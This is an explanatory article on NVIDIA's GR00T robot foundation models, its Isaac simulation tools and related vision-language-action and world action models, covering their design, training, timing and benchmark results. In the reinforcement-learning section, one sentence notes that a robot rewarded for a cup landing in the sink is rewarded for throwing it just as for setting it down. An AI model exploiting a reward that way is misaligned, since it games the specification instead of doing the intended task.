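# Robot foundation models and simulation-trained humanoids: NVIDIA's GR00T and Isaac and the progress of embodied AI

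## What robot foundation models, GR00T and Isaac are

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers pretrain on varied data from robots and people and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. Developers hope that one network can run many machines and do many jobs, where engineers used to write a separate program for each. GR00T, short for Generalist Robot 00 Technology, is the family of these models from NVIDIA, the American company whose chips run much of the world's AI. Isaac is NVIDIA's set of software tools for simulating and training robots, so that they make their early mistakes in simulation. Google, the American start-up Physical Intelligence and several Chinese firms build competing models.

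### From fixed motions to learned policies

Most factory robots do not learn. A welding arm on a car line moves through a list of positions that a technician entered, at the same speed every time. This works because the factory brings each car body to the same spot. If the body were a hand's width out of place, the arm would miss the weld point. Some arms have cameras that correct for small shifts, but an engineer still has to set them up for one known part and job. Within these limits, the method has been very successful. Four manufacturers alone, FANUC, ABB Robotics, Yaskawa and KUKA, have installed more than two million robots, according to NVIDIA (2026).

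Now suppose a person tells a humanoid in a kitchen to put a cup in the sink. No technician can list the positions beforehand. The cup may stand behind the kettle or lie on its side, and it may be half full. The robot needs a policy: a function that maps what it senses, and any instruction, to its next movements. For a GR00T model, NVIDIA lists three inputs, namely video from the robot's cameras, a command in ordinary language and the current positions of the joints. In symbols,

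(a₁, a₂, …, a_H) = π(images, instruction, joint positions)

where π is the policy and each a is one small movement of the whole robot. The H movements together form an action chunk, a short sequence that the network predicts in one pass. GR00T expresses them as relative motions: how far each joint should turn from where it is.

The number of numbers in each action a depends on the embodiment, meaning the particular robot body with its joints, hands and sensors. Each independent way the body can move is a degree of freedom, usually one joint. A common industrial arm has six, plus one for opening and closing its gripper, so seven numbers describe a movement. A humanoid with five-fingered hands can need ten times as many. Engineers cannot simply copy a policy from one robot to another, because a network trained only on a two-fingered gripper has no output for a ring finger, and the cup looks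 different from a camera on the wrist than from one on the head.

One of the two main ways to train a policy is imitation learning, in which the network copies demonstrations. For the cup, a person might drive the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation, and put cups in the sink a few hundred times while the computer records the camera images together with the joint movements. Training then adjusts the network until its predicted movements match the recorded ones. But the recordings cover only the situations the person got into. If the robot's hand drifts slightly off the usual path, it reaches a position that no demonstration covered, the network predicts a worse movement, and the hand drifts further.

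In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error instead of from demonstrations. A program scores each attempt with a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring movements more likely. The robot gets into many bad positions along the way, so it can learn to recover from them. But it may need millions of attempts, which would take years on a real robot and break many cups, so developers do most of this training in simulation. They also have to choose the reward carefully, because a robot rewarded whenever a cup ends up in the sink gets the same reward for throwing it there as for setting it down gently.

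Both methods are laborious if every new task starts from nothing. *GR00T N1*, the 2025 paper that introduced NVIDIA's first general robot model, argued for such a model because robots in the real world must do a wide range of tasks, and because data from real humanoids are slow and costly to collect. Developers therefore pretrain a model once on all available data, including video of people, and then post-train it, which means continuing the training on a particular robot or task. A laboratory that wants its own humanoid to clear cups would record a small set of demonstrations on that machine and post-train the model on them. A main point of competition among developers is now how few demonstrations the model needs.

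### The layers of control

Developers usually split the work of moving the cup among several stacked controllers, each running faster and handling a narrower task than the one above it.

The planner is at the top and works over seconds. It breaks the instruction into steps (walk to the counter, grasp the cup, carry it, let go) and checks whether each one succeeded. A general-purpose AI model can fill this role, but such models are slow. In tests that NVIDIA published in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drove simulated robots and took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

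The policy then takes one step of the plan, such as "grasp the cup", and issues action chunks several times a second. GR00T 2 Turbo, a light version of NVIDIA's newest model, takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, or roughly eight predictions a second, on the computer inside a G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree.

A whole-body controller runs below the policy. It is itself a fast policy that keeps the humanoid balanced while it carries out the commanded movements, typically at tens of steps a second. When the arm reaches out with a full cup, the robot's weight moves forward, and the hips and ankles have to compensate or the robot topples. This is much less of a problem for a robot on a heavy wheeled base. At the lowest level, motor controllers compare each joint's actual position or force with the commanded one and correct the current, hundreds of times a second or more.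 The hands on the Agile ONE SN, a humanoid platform due in early 2027, adjust their force 1,000 times a second, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026). At that rate, the grip can tighten before a wet cup slips far.

The systems are stacked because they run at different speeds. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds over one decision, in which time GR00T 2 Turbo could make about 150 predictions, and a humanoid that trips is on the floor in about one second. Action chunks cover the smaller gap between the policy and the controller below it. If a chunk holds 20 movements and the controller plays them at 50 a second, the chunk lasts 0.4 seconds, so the policy has time to compute the next one while the arm is still moving. But by the end of that chunk, the robot is acting on images about half a second old. If someone moves a cup the robot is reaching for, the hand keeps going to the old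 place until a new chunk arrives.

### Why humanoids, and what the shape costs

The usual argument for humanoid robots is that people have built the world around their own bodies. Stairs, door handles, shelves and sinks suit a machine with two legs, two arms and hands at about human height, so a home doesn't need to be remodeled for it. *GR00T N1* cites humanoids' human-like physique and versatility. Humanoids also appeal to people who train models, because video of people at work is plentiful and the movements in it carry over more directly to a robot with similar arms and fingers.

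The argument for humanoids is strongest where the work is varied and the building can't be altered. It is much weaker in a warehouse with a flat floor, where a wheeled robot can go anywhere a worker can.

The reference humanoid, a standard research robot that NVIDIA (2026) announced on 1 June 2026, shows the drawbacks of a humanoid body. It combines a Unitree H2 Plus body, nearly six feet tall and weighing 150 pounds (68 kg), with two five-fingered hands made by Sharpa. The body has 31 degrees of freedom and each hand has 22, for a total of 75. A wheeled base with two seven-joint arms and simple grippers has about 19, and it stays upright when the power fails. The humanoid's rated load is only 7 kg per arm, with a peak of 15 kg. Its 0.972 kilowatt-hour battery lasts about three hours, so an eight-hour shift requires at least two battery changes or long pauses to recharge. These figures imply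 an average draw of about 320 watts, and the onboard computer can use up to 130 watts, or two fifths of that.

Robotics laboratories often spend years and millions of dollars on motors, balancing algorithms and hands before they can start on higher-level skills, as Bild pointed out in *I Am GR00T* when the reference design appeared. A shared design saves them part of that time and money, but it does not improve balance or battery life.

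Much of the research under the GR00T name does not need legs. Azzolini, Bjorck, Blukis and their co-workers ran experiments with GR00T N1.6, the December 2025 version, on the Unitree G1 humanoid and on a pair of YAM arms, which are light research arms without a body. Results from arms on a table are evidence about handling objects, but they provide little evidence of whether a humanoid could walk to that table and do the same job.

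### What the NVIDIA names refer to

NVIDIA's name "Isaac GR00T" can mean either the models alone or the whole platform for developing humanoids, including data, simulators and an onboard computer. In the table, GR00T means only the models.

| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| GR00T | Family of robot foundation models |
| Isaac Sim | Simulator for building virtual robots and scenes and checking policies in them |
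| Isaac Lab | Open-source framework for training policies in simulation |
| PhysX | NVIDIA's older physics engine, which computes motion, contact and friction |
| Newton | Newer open-source physics engine, which also handles cables, cloth and complex hands |
| Cosmos | Video and world models, which generate synthetic scenes and predict how a scene will change |
| Jetson Thor | Computer that sits inside the robot and runs its policies |
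| Reference humanoid | Unitree H2 Plus body with Sharpa hands, Jetson Thor and GR00T software |

Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab are easy to mix up. Developers train a policy in Isaac Lab and validate it in Isaac Sim, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robots* page. In Isaac Lab 3.0, researchers can switch the underlying physics engine between PhysX and Newton. NVIDIA developed Newton with Google DeepMind and Disney Research, according to SiliconANGLE's *With new open models and simulation libraries, Nvidia aims to accelerate robotics* (2025).

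In NVIDIA's recommended workflow, a team teaching a humanoid to clear cups records demonstrations by teleoperation, post-trains a GR00T model on them, tests the model in simulation and then exports it to the Jetson Thor inside the robot.

### The releases, 2024 to 2026

GR00T began in 2024 as Project GR00T, which was not yet a model that anyone could download. Huang, in *NVIDIA Advances Robot Learning and Humanoid Development*, described it that year as an initiative to speed up humanoid development, and announced the general release of Isaac Lab alongside it. (This is Spencer Huang. Jensen Huang was the company's chief executive.)

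The first model, GR00T N1, came out in March 2025. It was a vision-language-action model, a policy built on a model of images and text. NVIDIA trained it on human video, real and simulated robot recordings, and synthetic data. The company published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that other laboratories could run and post-train the model. *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1* describes two-handed household tasks on humanoids made by Fourier and 1X.

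NVIDIA announced N1.5, an update to N1, in May 2025. Its research page of 11 June, *GR00T N1.5* (2025), reported better results than N1 both in simulation and on a real Fourier robot. The company announced N1.6 at a conference in South Korea that September and described it in detail in December. Azzolini and colleagues acknowledged that it remained hard for N1.6 and models of its type to follow instructions across many tasks and to handle tasks unlike those in training.

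In March 2026 NVIDIA opened early access to N1.7 and Isaac Lab 3.0, and in April it published N1.7 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At the March event the company also previewed a successor, GR00T N2. N2 has a different design, called a world action model, which learns to predict future images together with the robot's movements.

The reference humanoid followed in June, and Unitree is due to sell it from late 2026. NVIDIA extended the line on 21 October at its GTC conference in Berlin, where the Munich company Agile Robots launched a smaller machine, the Agile ONE SN. It is 1.4 metres tall, weighs 40 kg and can carry 3 kg per arm, with 31 degrees of freedom in the body and 20 more in each hand. NVIDIA also released Isaac OS, which connects models to a robot's sensors and motors. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) announced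 version 3.5 of Cosmos.

On 9 November 2026, at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas, NVIDIA presented Isaac Lab 3.0 and GR00T 2, its first world action model with the plain number in its name. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced both as new, but 凤凰网 had reported Isaac Lab 3.0 as generally available at the Berlin event three weeks earlier.

GR00T 2 is not yet publicly available. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of the human video behind it and promised the weights and code for December, as 易 reported. Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, noted that the company had not yet named a licence, whose terms will determine whether robot makers can build products on the model. NVIDIA again listed GR00T 2 among its open models on 1 December, but as of 5 December there was no sign that the weights were out, and N1.7 was still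 the newest version that outside laboratories could download.

### NVIDIA's commercial interest

NVIDIA gives away most of this software and sells the chips it runs on. The company recommends its DGX systems for training the models, its RTX PRO graphics cards for simulation and Jetson Thor for the robot itself. NVIDIA priced one Jetson module, the T4000, at $1,999 each for orders of a thousand, so a single robot computer is a small sale. But training and simulation need many more chips than the robot carries, and a firm that builds on GR00T has reason to buy all three products. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, compares this with the rest of NVIDIA's AI business, in which it supplies computing and software and others make the finished product.

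NVIDIA gains if robot makers believe that general-purpose humanoids are close. Jensen Huang, whose resignation as chief executive NVIDIA announced in November, called them a "multitrillion-dollar economic opportunity" in June. Praise from NVIDIA's partners should also be read with caution. NVIDIA plans to invest in RLWRLD, one of the robot developers in its November showcase, according to The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026).

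Most published GR00T performance figures also come from NVIDIA. Open weights are the best check on them, because any laboratory with a suitable robot can repeat the tests. Laboratories can do this now with N1.7 but will have to wait for the December release to test GR00T 2.

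## How a vision-language-action model produces movement

The downloadable GR00T models, from N1 to N1.7, all share one design. A vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller second network turns the result into an action chunk. NVIDIA has changed most of the parts since N1, but *GR00T N1* still describes the design most fully, so this section starts with that model.

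### Inside GR00T N1

When told to "put the cup in the sink", N1 scales each camera image to 224 by 224 pixels and converts it into 64 tokens. A token is a list of numbers that represents a patch of an image or a fragment of text. The image and instruction tokens then pass through Eagle-2, a vision-language model pretrained on internet data. N1 uses the numbers that Eagle-2 computes at its twelfth layer, partway through the model, rather than having it describe the images in words. NVIDIA found that using this layer was faster than using the last one and gave a higher success rate.

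N1 processes joint positions separately, using a small encoder network for each embodiment. The encoder maps that robot's joint positions, however many there are, to a list of fixed length, so the large shared network handles every robot in the same format.

That shared network is a diffusion transformer, a type of network that turns random noise into a clean result over several passes. It starts from 16 noisy actions, which will become the next chunk, and alternates between self-attention and cross-attention. In self-attention, the actions and the joint positions exchange information, so that the elbow's movement fits the wrist's. In cross-attention, they take in information from Eagle-2's tokens, so the cup's position in the picture can affect the arm's movement. A decoder specific to each embodiment then converts the 16 results into commands for that robot's joints. A laboratory with a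 new robot needs a new encoder and decoder but can keep everything in between.

N1 has 2.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 1.34 billion of them in the vision-language model. N1 produces a chunk of 16 actions in 63.9 milliseconds on an L40, a server graphics card. NVIDIA recorded its demonstrations on the Fourier GR-1 humanoid at 20 steps a second. At that rate, a chunk covers 0.8 seconds of movement.

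NVIDIA calls the vision-language model "System 2" and the action network "System 1", after the slow and fast thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The names somewhat overstate the resemblance to human thinking. Training adjusts the two networks together, and the model does not reason in words between seeing the cup and reaching for it.

### Flow matching

Starting a movement from noise lets flow matching avoid averaging different demonstrations. If a kettle stands in front of the cup, for example, half of the demonstrators might reach around it on the left and half on the right. A network trained only to minimize its average squared error would learn the average of the two paths, which runs straight into the kettle.

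In training, the computer takes a recorded chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

A_τ = τ·A + (1 − τ)·ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture, τ, the joint positions and the tokens from the vision-language model. Its task is to predict the velocity that leads from the noise to the recording:

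v = A − ε

The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true velocity. (The N1 paper prints the target with the opposite sign, ε − A. This must be a slip, because the paper's own rule for generating movements would then lead away from the recording. Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, and Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, print A − ε for action networks of the same type.)

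On the robot there is no recording, only noise and the trained network. The computer draws fresh noise and moves along the predicted velocity in K equal steps, a procedure known as Euler integration:

A_(τ + 1/K) = A_τ + (1/K)·v

N1 uses four steps. For example, if a joint's recorded value is 0.30 and the noise is −0.50, the target velocity is 0.30 − (−0.50) = 0.80. If the network has learned this velocity exactly, each step adds 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and the value goes from −0.50 to −0.30, −0.10, 0.10 and 0.30.

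One big step would have worked just as well in that example, but the extra steps matter when there are several good answers. Suppose −1 means passing the kettle on the left and +1 means passing it on the right, both are equally common in the demonstrations, and the starting noise is again −0.50. Pure noise contains no information about the side, so the best first prediction points at the average, 0. A single full step would end there, and the arm would hit the kettle. With four steps, a perfectly trained network gives −0.38, −0.31, −0.42 and −1.00. The value drifts toward the middle at first, but as the noise shrinks, the left-hand path becomes more likely, and the last step reaches it. If the noise had been +0.50, the arm would have gone around on the right.

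Every step requires another pass through the action network, while the vision-language model runs only once per chunk. Yu and colleagues measured about 70 milliseconds for a GR00T-type action network, more than half of the total time when the vision-language model had 2 billion parameters. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reduces the process to a single step by starting from the robot's last ten executed actions instead of noise. This is a reasonable bet, since an arm's next movements usually resemble its last ones.

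### Actions as tokens, and the π models

The main alternative treats movement like text. An engineer might divide each joint's range into 256 intervals and give each interval its own token. The language model then generates the next movement as it would the next word. Google's RT-2 and the open model OpenVLA use action tokens. This approach needs no second network, and it also handles the kettle, because the model picks one interval instead of averaging them. But it is slow, because a simple scheme generates the numbers one after another. An arm controlled by seven numbers at 50 steps a second needs 350 numbers for each second of movement.

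Physical Intelligence introduced an action tokenizer called FAST in January 2025 and reported that general-purpose policies trained five times faster with it. Yu and colleagues collected published scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. OpenVLA averaged 76.5% and π0, Physical Intelligence's first flow-matching model, averaged 94.2%. The gap was wider on tasks with several steps in a row, where OpenVLA scored 53.7% and π0 scored 85.2%. The two models also differ in their vision-language models and training data, so the action format explains only part of the gap.

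Physical Intelligence now uses both formats. *π0* (2024) describes a model with 3.3 billion parameters, released five months before N1. Of those parameters, 300 million form an "action expert" that generates 50-step chunks by flow matching. π0.5 followed in April 2025 and could clean kitchens and bedrooms it had never been in. The company then found, as NVIDIA did, that training on robot data can damage what the vision-language model learned from the internet. To prevent this, it trains the vision-language part to predict FAST tokens and the action expert to do flow matching, and blocks the expert's training corrections from changing the vision-language part.

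*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the April 2026 version, which has about 5 billion parameters. It is built on a 4-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 3 family, with an action expert of 860 million parameters. The main change is in the prompt. Each training recording is labeled with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time the developers ask for quality 5 and no mistakes, so they can train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to be clumsy. The prompt can also include a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which is a step toward the world action models described in the next section.

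In the company's own tests, π0.7 matched earlier models that had each gone through reinforcement learning for one job, such as making espresso or building boxes. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data included no laundry tasks for those arms. It did so about as well as expert operators did on their first tries at controlling them. The T-shirt result is more interesting because foundation models are supposed to transfer skills between robots.

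Physical Intelligence opened a trial service in October, announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload demonstrations, post-train a model and run it over the internet. The announcement does not name the newest model on offer, and π0.7 remains the latest on the company's research list. Some early users had trouble with their network connections. Network delay matters more for a robot than for a chatbot because it adds to the time needed to get each chunk of actions.

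### What chunks are good for, and where they hurt

Chunks keep the robot to one plan, as well as giving the computer time to compute. If the network drew new noise every 20 milliseconds and the robot executed only the first movement each time, the robot could start left around the kettle, then right, then left again. When it executes a whole chunk, it keeps to one side for the length of that chunk.

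Executing actions in chunks makes the robot slower to react. π0.7 predicts 50 steps, which is one second on most of the company's robots, and executes the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new chunk. Its training allows for up to 240 milliseconds of computing delay. If the cup slips out of the hand just after the cameras have taken a picture, the next picture may come half a second later and the new chunk up to 240 milliseconds after that, so the robot can take nearly three quarters of a second to respond. A cup that falls from a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. No policy with this timing will catch it, so the force control in the fingers has to prevent the slip.

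Executing fewer steps per chunk shortens the delay, but it uses more computing power and creates more joins between chunks, where the movement can jerk. Physical Intelligence addresses the jerking with real-time chunking, in which the robot keeps executing the old chunk while the computer works on the next one. The network receives the movements already under way so that the new chunk continues from them. NVIDIA adopted the technique for N1.6 and found that it made movements smoother and more robust.

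### What N1 could do on a real humanoid

NVIDIA tested N1 on the GR-1 in 13 tabletop tasks, which involved placing objects in containers, putting things in drawers and cabinets and closing them, handling machine parts, and passing a cylinder from one robot to another. For each task, operators recorded between 15 minutes and 3 hours of demonstrations. NVIDIA compared N1 with Diffusion Policy, an established imitation-learning method that also generates actions from noise but starts each task without pretraining.

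| Training data | Diffusion Policy | GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the demonstrations | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| All demonstrations | 46.4% | 76.8% |

With a tenth of the data, N1 came close to Diffusion Policy trained on all of it, which is the best evidence in *GR00T N1* that pretraining helps. The figures slightly overstate success rates because NVIDIA gave partial credit for half-finished attempts, and most tasks had only ten trials. N1's advantage also varied by task. On the machine-part tasks, it scored 31.0% with a tenth of the data, about half of Diffusion Policy's 61.0% with the full set.

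In one test described in the paper, NVIDIA placed an apple to the left of the robot's hands and told the robot to put it in a basket. The pretrained N1 grasped the apple with its left hand, passed it to the right and dropped it in, somewhat jerkily. Post-training on demonstrations that used only the right hand made the model's movements smoother and more accurate, but it could no longer do this task. A customer who adapts a general model to one job may well end up with a robot that does only that job.

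### N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7

For N1.5, NVIDIA froze the vision-language model so robot training could no longer alter it, a blunter solution than Physical Intelligence's to the same problem. NVIDIA also updated the model to better recognize the objects an instruction refers to, and added a training objective that rewards the action network for predicting a compressed summary of the future scene. N1.5 performed much better than N1 in NVIDIA's tests.

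| Test | N1 | N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GR-1: reached for the fruit named in the instruction | 46.6% | 93.3% |
| GR-1: put that fruit on the plate | 43.3% | 83.0% |
| Unitree G1: same kind of task, after 1,000 demonstrations | 44.0% | 98.8% |
| GR-1: ten new objects, no demonstrations | 0% | 15.0% |
| Twelve new kinds of action | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Simulated kitchen tasks, 30 demonstrations each | 17.4% | 47.5% |

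In the test in the first row, there were two fruits on the table, so a robot that ignored the instruction would pick the right one half of the time. N1 did slightly worse than that. It had learned to put fruit on plates but not to follow instructions about which fruit to pick. N1.5 fixed this for simple choices. New objects and new actions remained hard, and N1.5 reached 38.3% on new actions only after NVIDIA had trained it on synthetic videos of those same actions.

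NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) doubled the action network from 16 layers to 32 and replaced Eagle with a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos model. It also partly reversed the freeze, letting pretraining adjust the top four layers of the vision-language model. For most robots, N1.6 predicts how far each joint should move from its present position, where earlier versions predicted the position itself. Movements became smoother and more accurate, but with small datasets the errors tended to add up. If the arm is slightly off, an instruction to bring the elbow to 40 degrees corrects the error, while an instruction to bend it five degrees further carries the error forward. NVIDIA reported that N1.6 beat N1.5 in simulation and on three real robots, but warned that it needed more careful tuning because it overfitted more easily, memorizing its small post-training sets.

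N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, changed the training data more than the architecture. It has 3 billion parameters, a newer Cosmos model at its base and the same 32 layers in the action network. The main addition to the training data is 20,854 hours of video from cameras worn by people at work, and NVIDIA found that robots' dexterity improved steadily with the amount of such video. The model can also predict longer chunks of actions. A version that a developer post-trained to flatten T-shirts, published as *GR00T N1.7*, predicts 40 action steps at a time, still with four steps of flow matching.

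All of these models rest on a small vision-language model of about 2 billion parameters, while the best general-purpose AI models are hundreds of times larger. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues, from three Chinese universities and the robot maker Galbot, tested how much this limits performance. They attached N1.7's type of action network, trained from scratch each time, to frozen vision-language models of increasing size, up to a 552-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the largest version reached 87.8% success with ten demonstrations per task, while N1.7's own base model needed fifty to reach 85.6%. When the researchers changed the objects or surroundings, the largest version succeeded 45.1% of the time and none of the smaller ones exceeded 31.3%. On a real pair of robot arms, the largest version plugged in a charger in nine out of ten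 trials, compared with four for the small model.

Ten trials is very few, and at 45.1% the robot still fails more often than not when the scene is rearranged. The large version took a tolerable 216 milliseconds per chunk, against 115 for the small one, but it needed four H200 server chips to reach that speed, and those do not fit inside a humanoid. Still, the result suggests that part of what robots lack is general knowledge of the visual world, which developers of language models have already paid to train into their models.

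### Adding a memory

N1.7 acts on only the current camera images, not earlier ones, so a bigger vision-language model does not help it keep track of what it has already done. If it is told to put one spoon of sugar in a cup, it may add another, because the scene looks much the same before and after the first spoonful. This problem comes up often in longer tasks.

Simply adding an older image to the network's input can worsen its performance. When Jiang and colleagues added one past frame to N1.7, its score on a toy-car assembly task fell from 57% to 39.5%. They suspect that the network learns accidental links between past images and actions in the demonstrations, which cause errors when the robot acts on its own.

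Their own method, RoboTTT, was built at NVIDIA with Stanford University and the University of Texas at Austin on top of N1.7. It adds a very small network f to each layer of the action network. Ordinary parameters stay fixed once training ends, but those of f, called fast weights (W), keep changing while the robot works. At each moment the method computes three lists of numbers from the current tokens, a key K, a value V and a query Q, and does two things:

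W ← W − η·∇‖f_W(K) − V‖², then output = f_W(Q)

The first operation is one small training step, of size η, which makes f better at producing V from K and so stores some information about the present moment in W. The second retrieves the information that is useful now. Because f never grows, the computing time per chunk is the same after four minutes as after four seconds. The memory covers about the last 8,000 time steps, or a little over four minutes.

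On three assembly tasks with two YAM arms, RoboTTT averaged a completion score of 79%, against 42% for N1.7 with the same post-training data. RoboTTT finished the circuit-building task in 13 of 20 attempts, and N1.7 in 3. When a person pulled off a part that the robot had just fitted, RoboTTT put it back in 33 of 40 trials and N1.7 in 21. After watching one video of a person assembling a circuit in a new layout, RoboTTT copied the assembly in 6 of 10 trials. Its average score rose with longer memory in pretraining, from 43.9% with 1,000 time steps to 71.5% with 8,000, with no sign of leveling off.

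The hardest task was a ten-stage assembly that takes about five minutes. RoboTTT completed it in two of ten attempts, and N1.7 never did. The result is a first, but the success rate is too low for factory use. Jiang and colleagues note that training on longer histories takes more compute and that many kinds of failure remain.

Other groups are working on the same problem. π0.7 uses up to six earlier frames, one second apart, compressed to take up no more space than a single frame. Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that a related memory system could handle tasks longer than ten minutes. *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) uses RoboTTT's fast weights but trains them to keep only what the robot cannot recover from its current view or stored memories. In the sugar example, that would be the number of spoonfuls, since the cup and spoon are visible.

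## World action models and GR00T 2

A vision-language model can learn from still pictures and text which object is the cup, but not how a cup tips when a finger catches the rim. A VLA has to learn that from robot recordings, which are scarce. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. A VLA can carry a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because internet data cover what she looks like and robot data cover moving cans. But it fails to untie a shoelace if the robot data include no example of untying one. Azzolini and colleagues had acknowledged a similar limit in N1.6.

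A video generator already has some of what is missing, because continuing a clip of fingers pulling at a lace requires predicting roughly how laces move. It also needs no record of joint positions for training, because the next frame of the clip is the training target. A policy built on a video generator can therefore learn from video of people or other robots, even when the video contains no commands the robot could copy. That is the reasoning behind world action models (WAMs). N1.5's summary of the future scene was a small step in this direction, but N1.5 was still built on a vision-language model.

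### How DreamZero works

DreamZero, the model that Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, starts from Wan 2.1, an open video generator with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They changed little in it, adding only small networks that translate joint positions and actions into and out of the generator's own format. What DreamZero learns can be split into two factors:

p(video, actions | past frames, instruction, joints) = p(video | past frames, instruction, joints) × p(actions | past frames, video, joints)

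The first factor is ordinary video prediction. The second is inverse dynamics, which means working out the movement from its visible effect. If the cup rises off the counter in the next second with the robot's fingers around it, the shoulder and elbow must have turned by certain amounts. Only the second factor needs recordings with robot commands. Some groups train a separate network for each factor, but Ye and colleagues trained one network for both, expecting the actions to match the pictures more closely.

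Suppose the robot has to put a cup in the sink. An encoder compresses the views from all its cameras as one combined picture, and separate encoders process the instruction and the joint positions. DreamZero then generates a 1.6-second chunk of 48 actions and eight video frames, with the frames compressed into two. Training applies the flow matching described in the last section to the video and the actions together. The computer mixes noise into both, and the network predicts a velocity for each. Because τ is the same for both, the network denoises the picture of the cup in the hand together with the movement that puts it there, and it can use the partly denoised picture at every step to predict the movement. The network also receives up to about 6.6 seconds of actual recorded video from earlier.

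Video generators tend to drift when they build on their own output, because a small error in one frame carries into the next. DreamZero counters this by replacing its predicted frames with real camera frames after the robot carries out each chunk of actions. If the prediction showed the cup in the hand but the cup slipped, the model predicts the next chunk from frames that show the cup lying on the counter. The stored frames give the model 6.6 seconds of memory, which is too short for counting spoonfuls of sugar. Ye and colleagues did not test tasks that depend on memory.

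The DreamZero team tested whether video without commands helps. They filmed eight demonstrations of each of nine tasks absent from the model's training, which came to 12 minutes of video when people performed them and 20 minutes when a pair of YAM arms did. They used these clips only for video prediction and mixed them with the usual robot data. Average progress on the nine tasks, a score that gives credit for partly finished attempts, rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with the human clips and to 55.4% with the robot clips. Each figure has a standard error of 8 to 10 points, so the true gain could be much smaller, but the human clips took only 12 minutes of footage.

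### Making it fast enough

On a single GPU, the unoptimized version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to produce a 1.6-second chunk of actions, so the robot would have spent most of its time standing still. Ye and colleagues first let the robot carry out one chunk while the computer prepared the next. To keep the robot reactive, they aimed for a delay below about 200 milliseconds.

Several speedups came from the way video generators work. The network runs twice at each denoising step, once with the instruction and once without, so that the program can amplify the difference the instruction makes. Splitting these runs between two chips cut the time per step by 47%. The predicted velocity barely changes direction from one step to the next, so the program often reuses the previous one and computes a new one in only four of the 16 steps. Faster code and lower-precision numbers brought the total time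 down to about 350 milliseconds.

Going from four steps to one was harder. After a single step the video is still mostly noise, yet the actions have to be final. In ordinary training the video and the actions always carry the same amount of noise, so that combination never occurs. A variant called DreamZero-Flash has a final training stage in which the video is on average seven-eighths noise while the actions can have any noise level. On a table-clearing task, DreamZero made 83% progress with four steps and 52% with one, while DreamZero-Flash made 74% with one.

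Flash takes about 150 milliseconds per chunk, or roughly seven predictions a second, which is 38 times faster than the starting point. It needs two GB200 data-center chips to reach that speed, whereas VLAs can make more than 20 predictions a second on a consumer graphics card.

### Whether the robot needs the predicted video

The robot's motors use only the movements that DreamZero generates. But Ye and colleagues found that leaving out the video saved almost nothing, because the same 14-billion-parameter network still has to run the same number of steps.

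*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by splitting the model in two. A 5-billion-parameter video network, again from the Wan family, processes the current image once per chunk, and a separate 1-billion-parameter action network does the repeated denoising. During training, the video network still predicts future frames, but the action network cannot access them, so it learns to work without them. Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds per chunk on one RTX 5090D graphics card, while a version that generates the video first and then the actions takes 810 milliseconds.

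Yuan and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the robot maker Galaxea AI compared four versions of this model on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks.

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Video prediction in training only (Fast-WAM) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions generated together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video generated first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
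| No video prediction, even in training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating video at run time made hardly any difference on average, but dropping video from training lowered the RoboTwin score by 8 points. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may help mainly through what the network learns from it during training.

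But the robots in these simulations were tested on tasks they had been trained on, with 27,500 demonstrations for RoboTwin. *iWAM* (November 2026) extends the comparison to tasks and surroundings that were not in the training data. There Fast-WAM performs much worse than the version that generates the video first. The paper compares this to language models, which generalize better when they compute intermediate steps before answering. It proposes training a network to produce a compact substitute for the predicted future in a single pass. This substitute keeps the information that matters for the movement, without generating the full image.

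The two findings are compatible. A robot that folds the same towels every day has little use for predicted video and benefits more from the fourfold gain in speed, while a robot untying a shoelace for the first time seems to need some form of the prediction. It is still unclear how rough that prediction can be, though DreamZero-Flash kept most of its performance with barely formed video.

### World action models against VLAs

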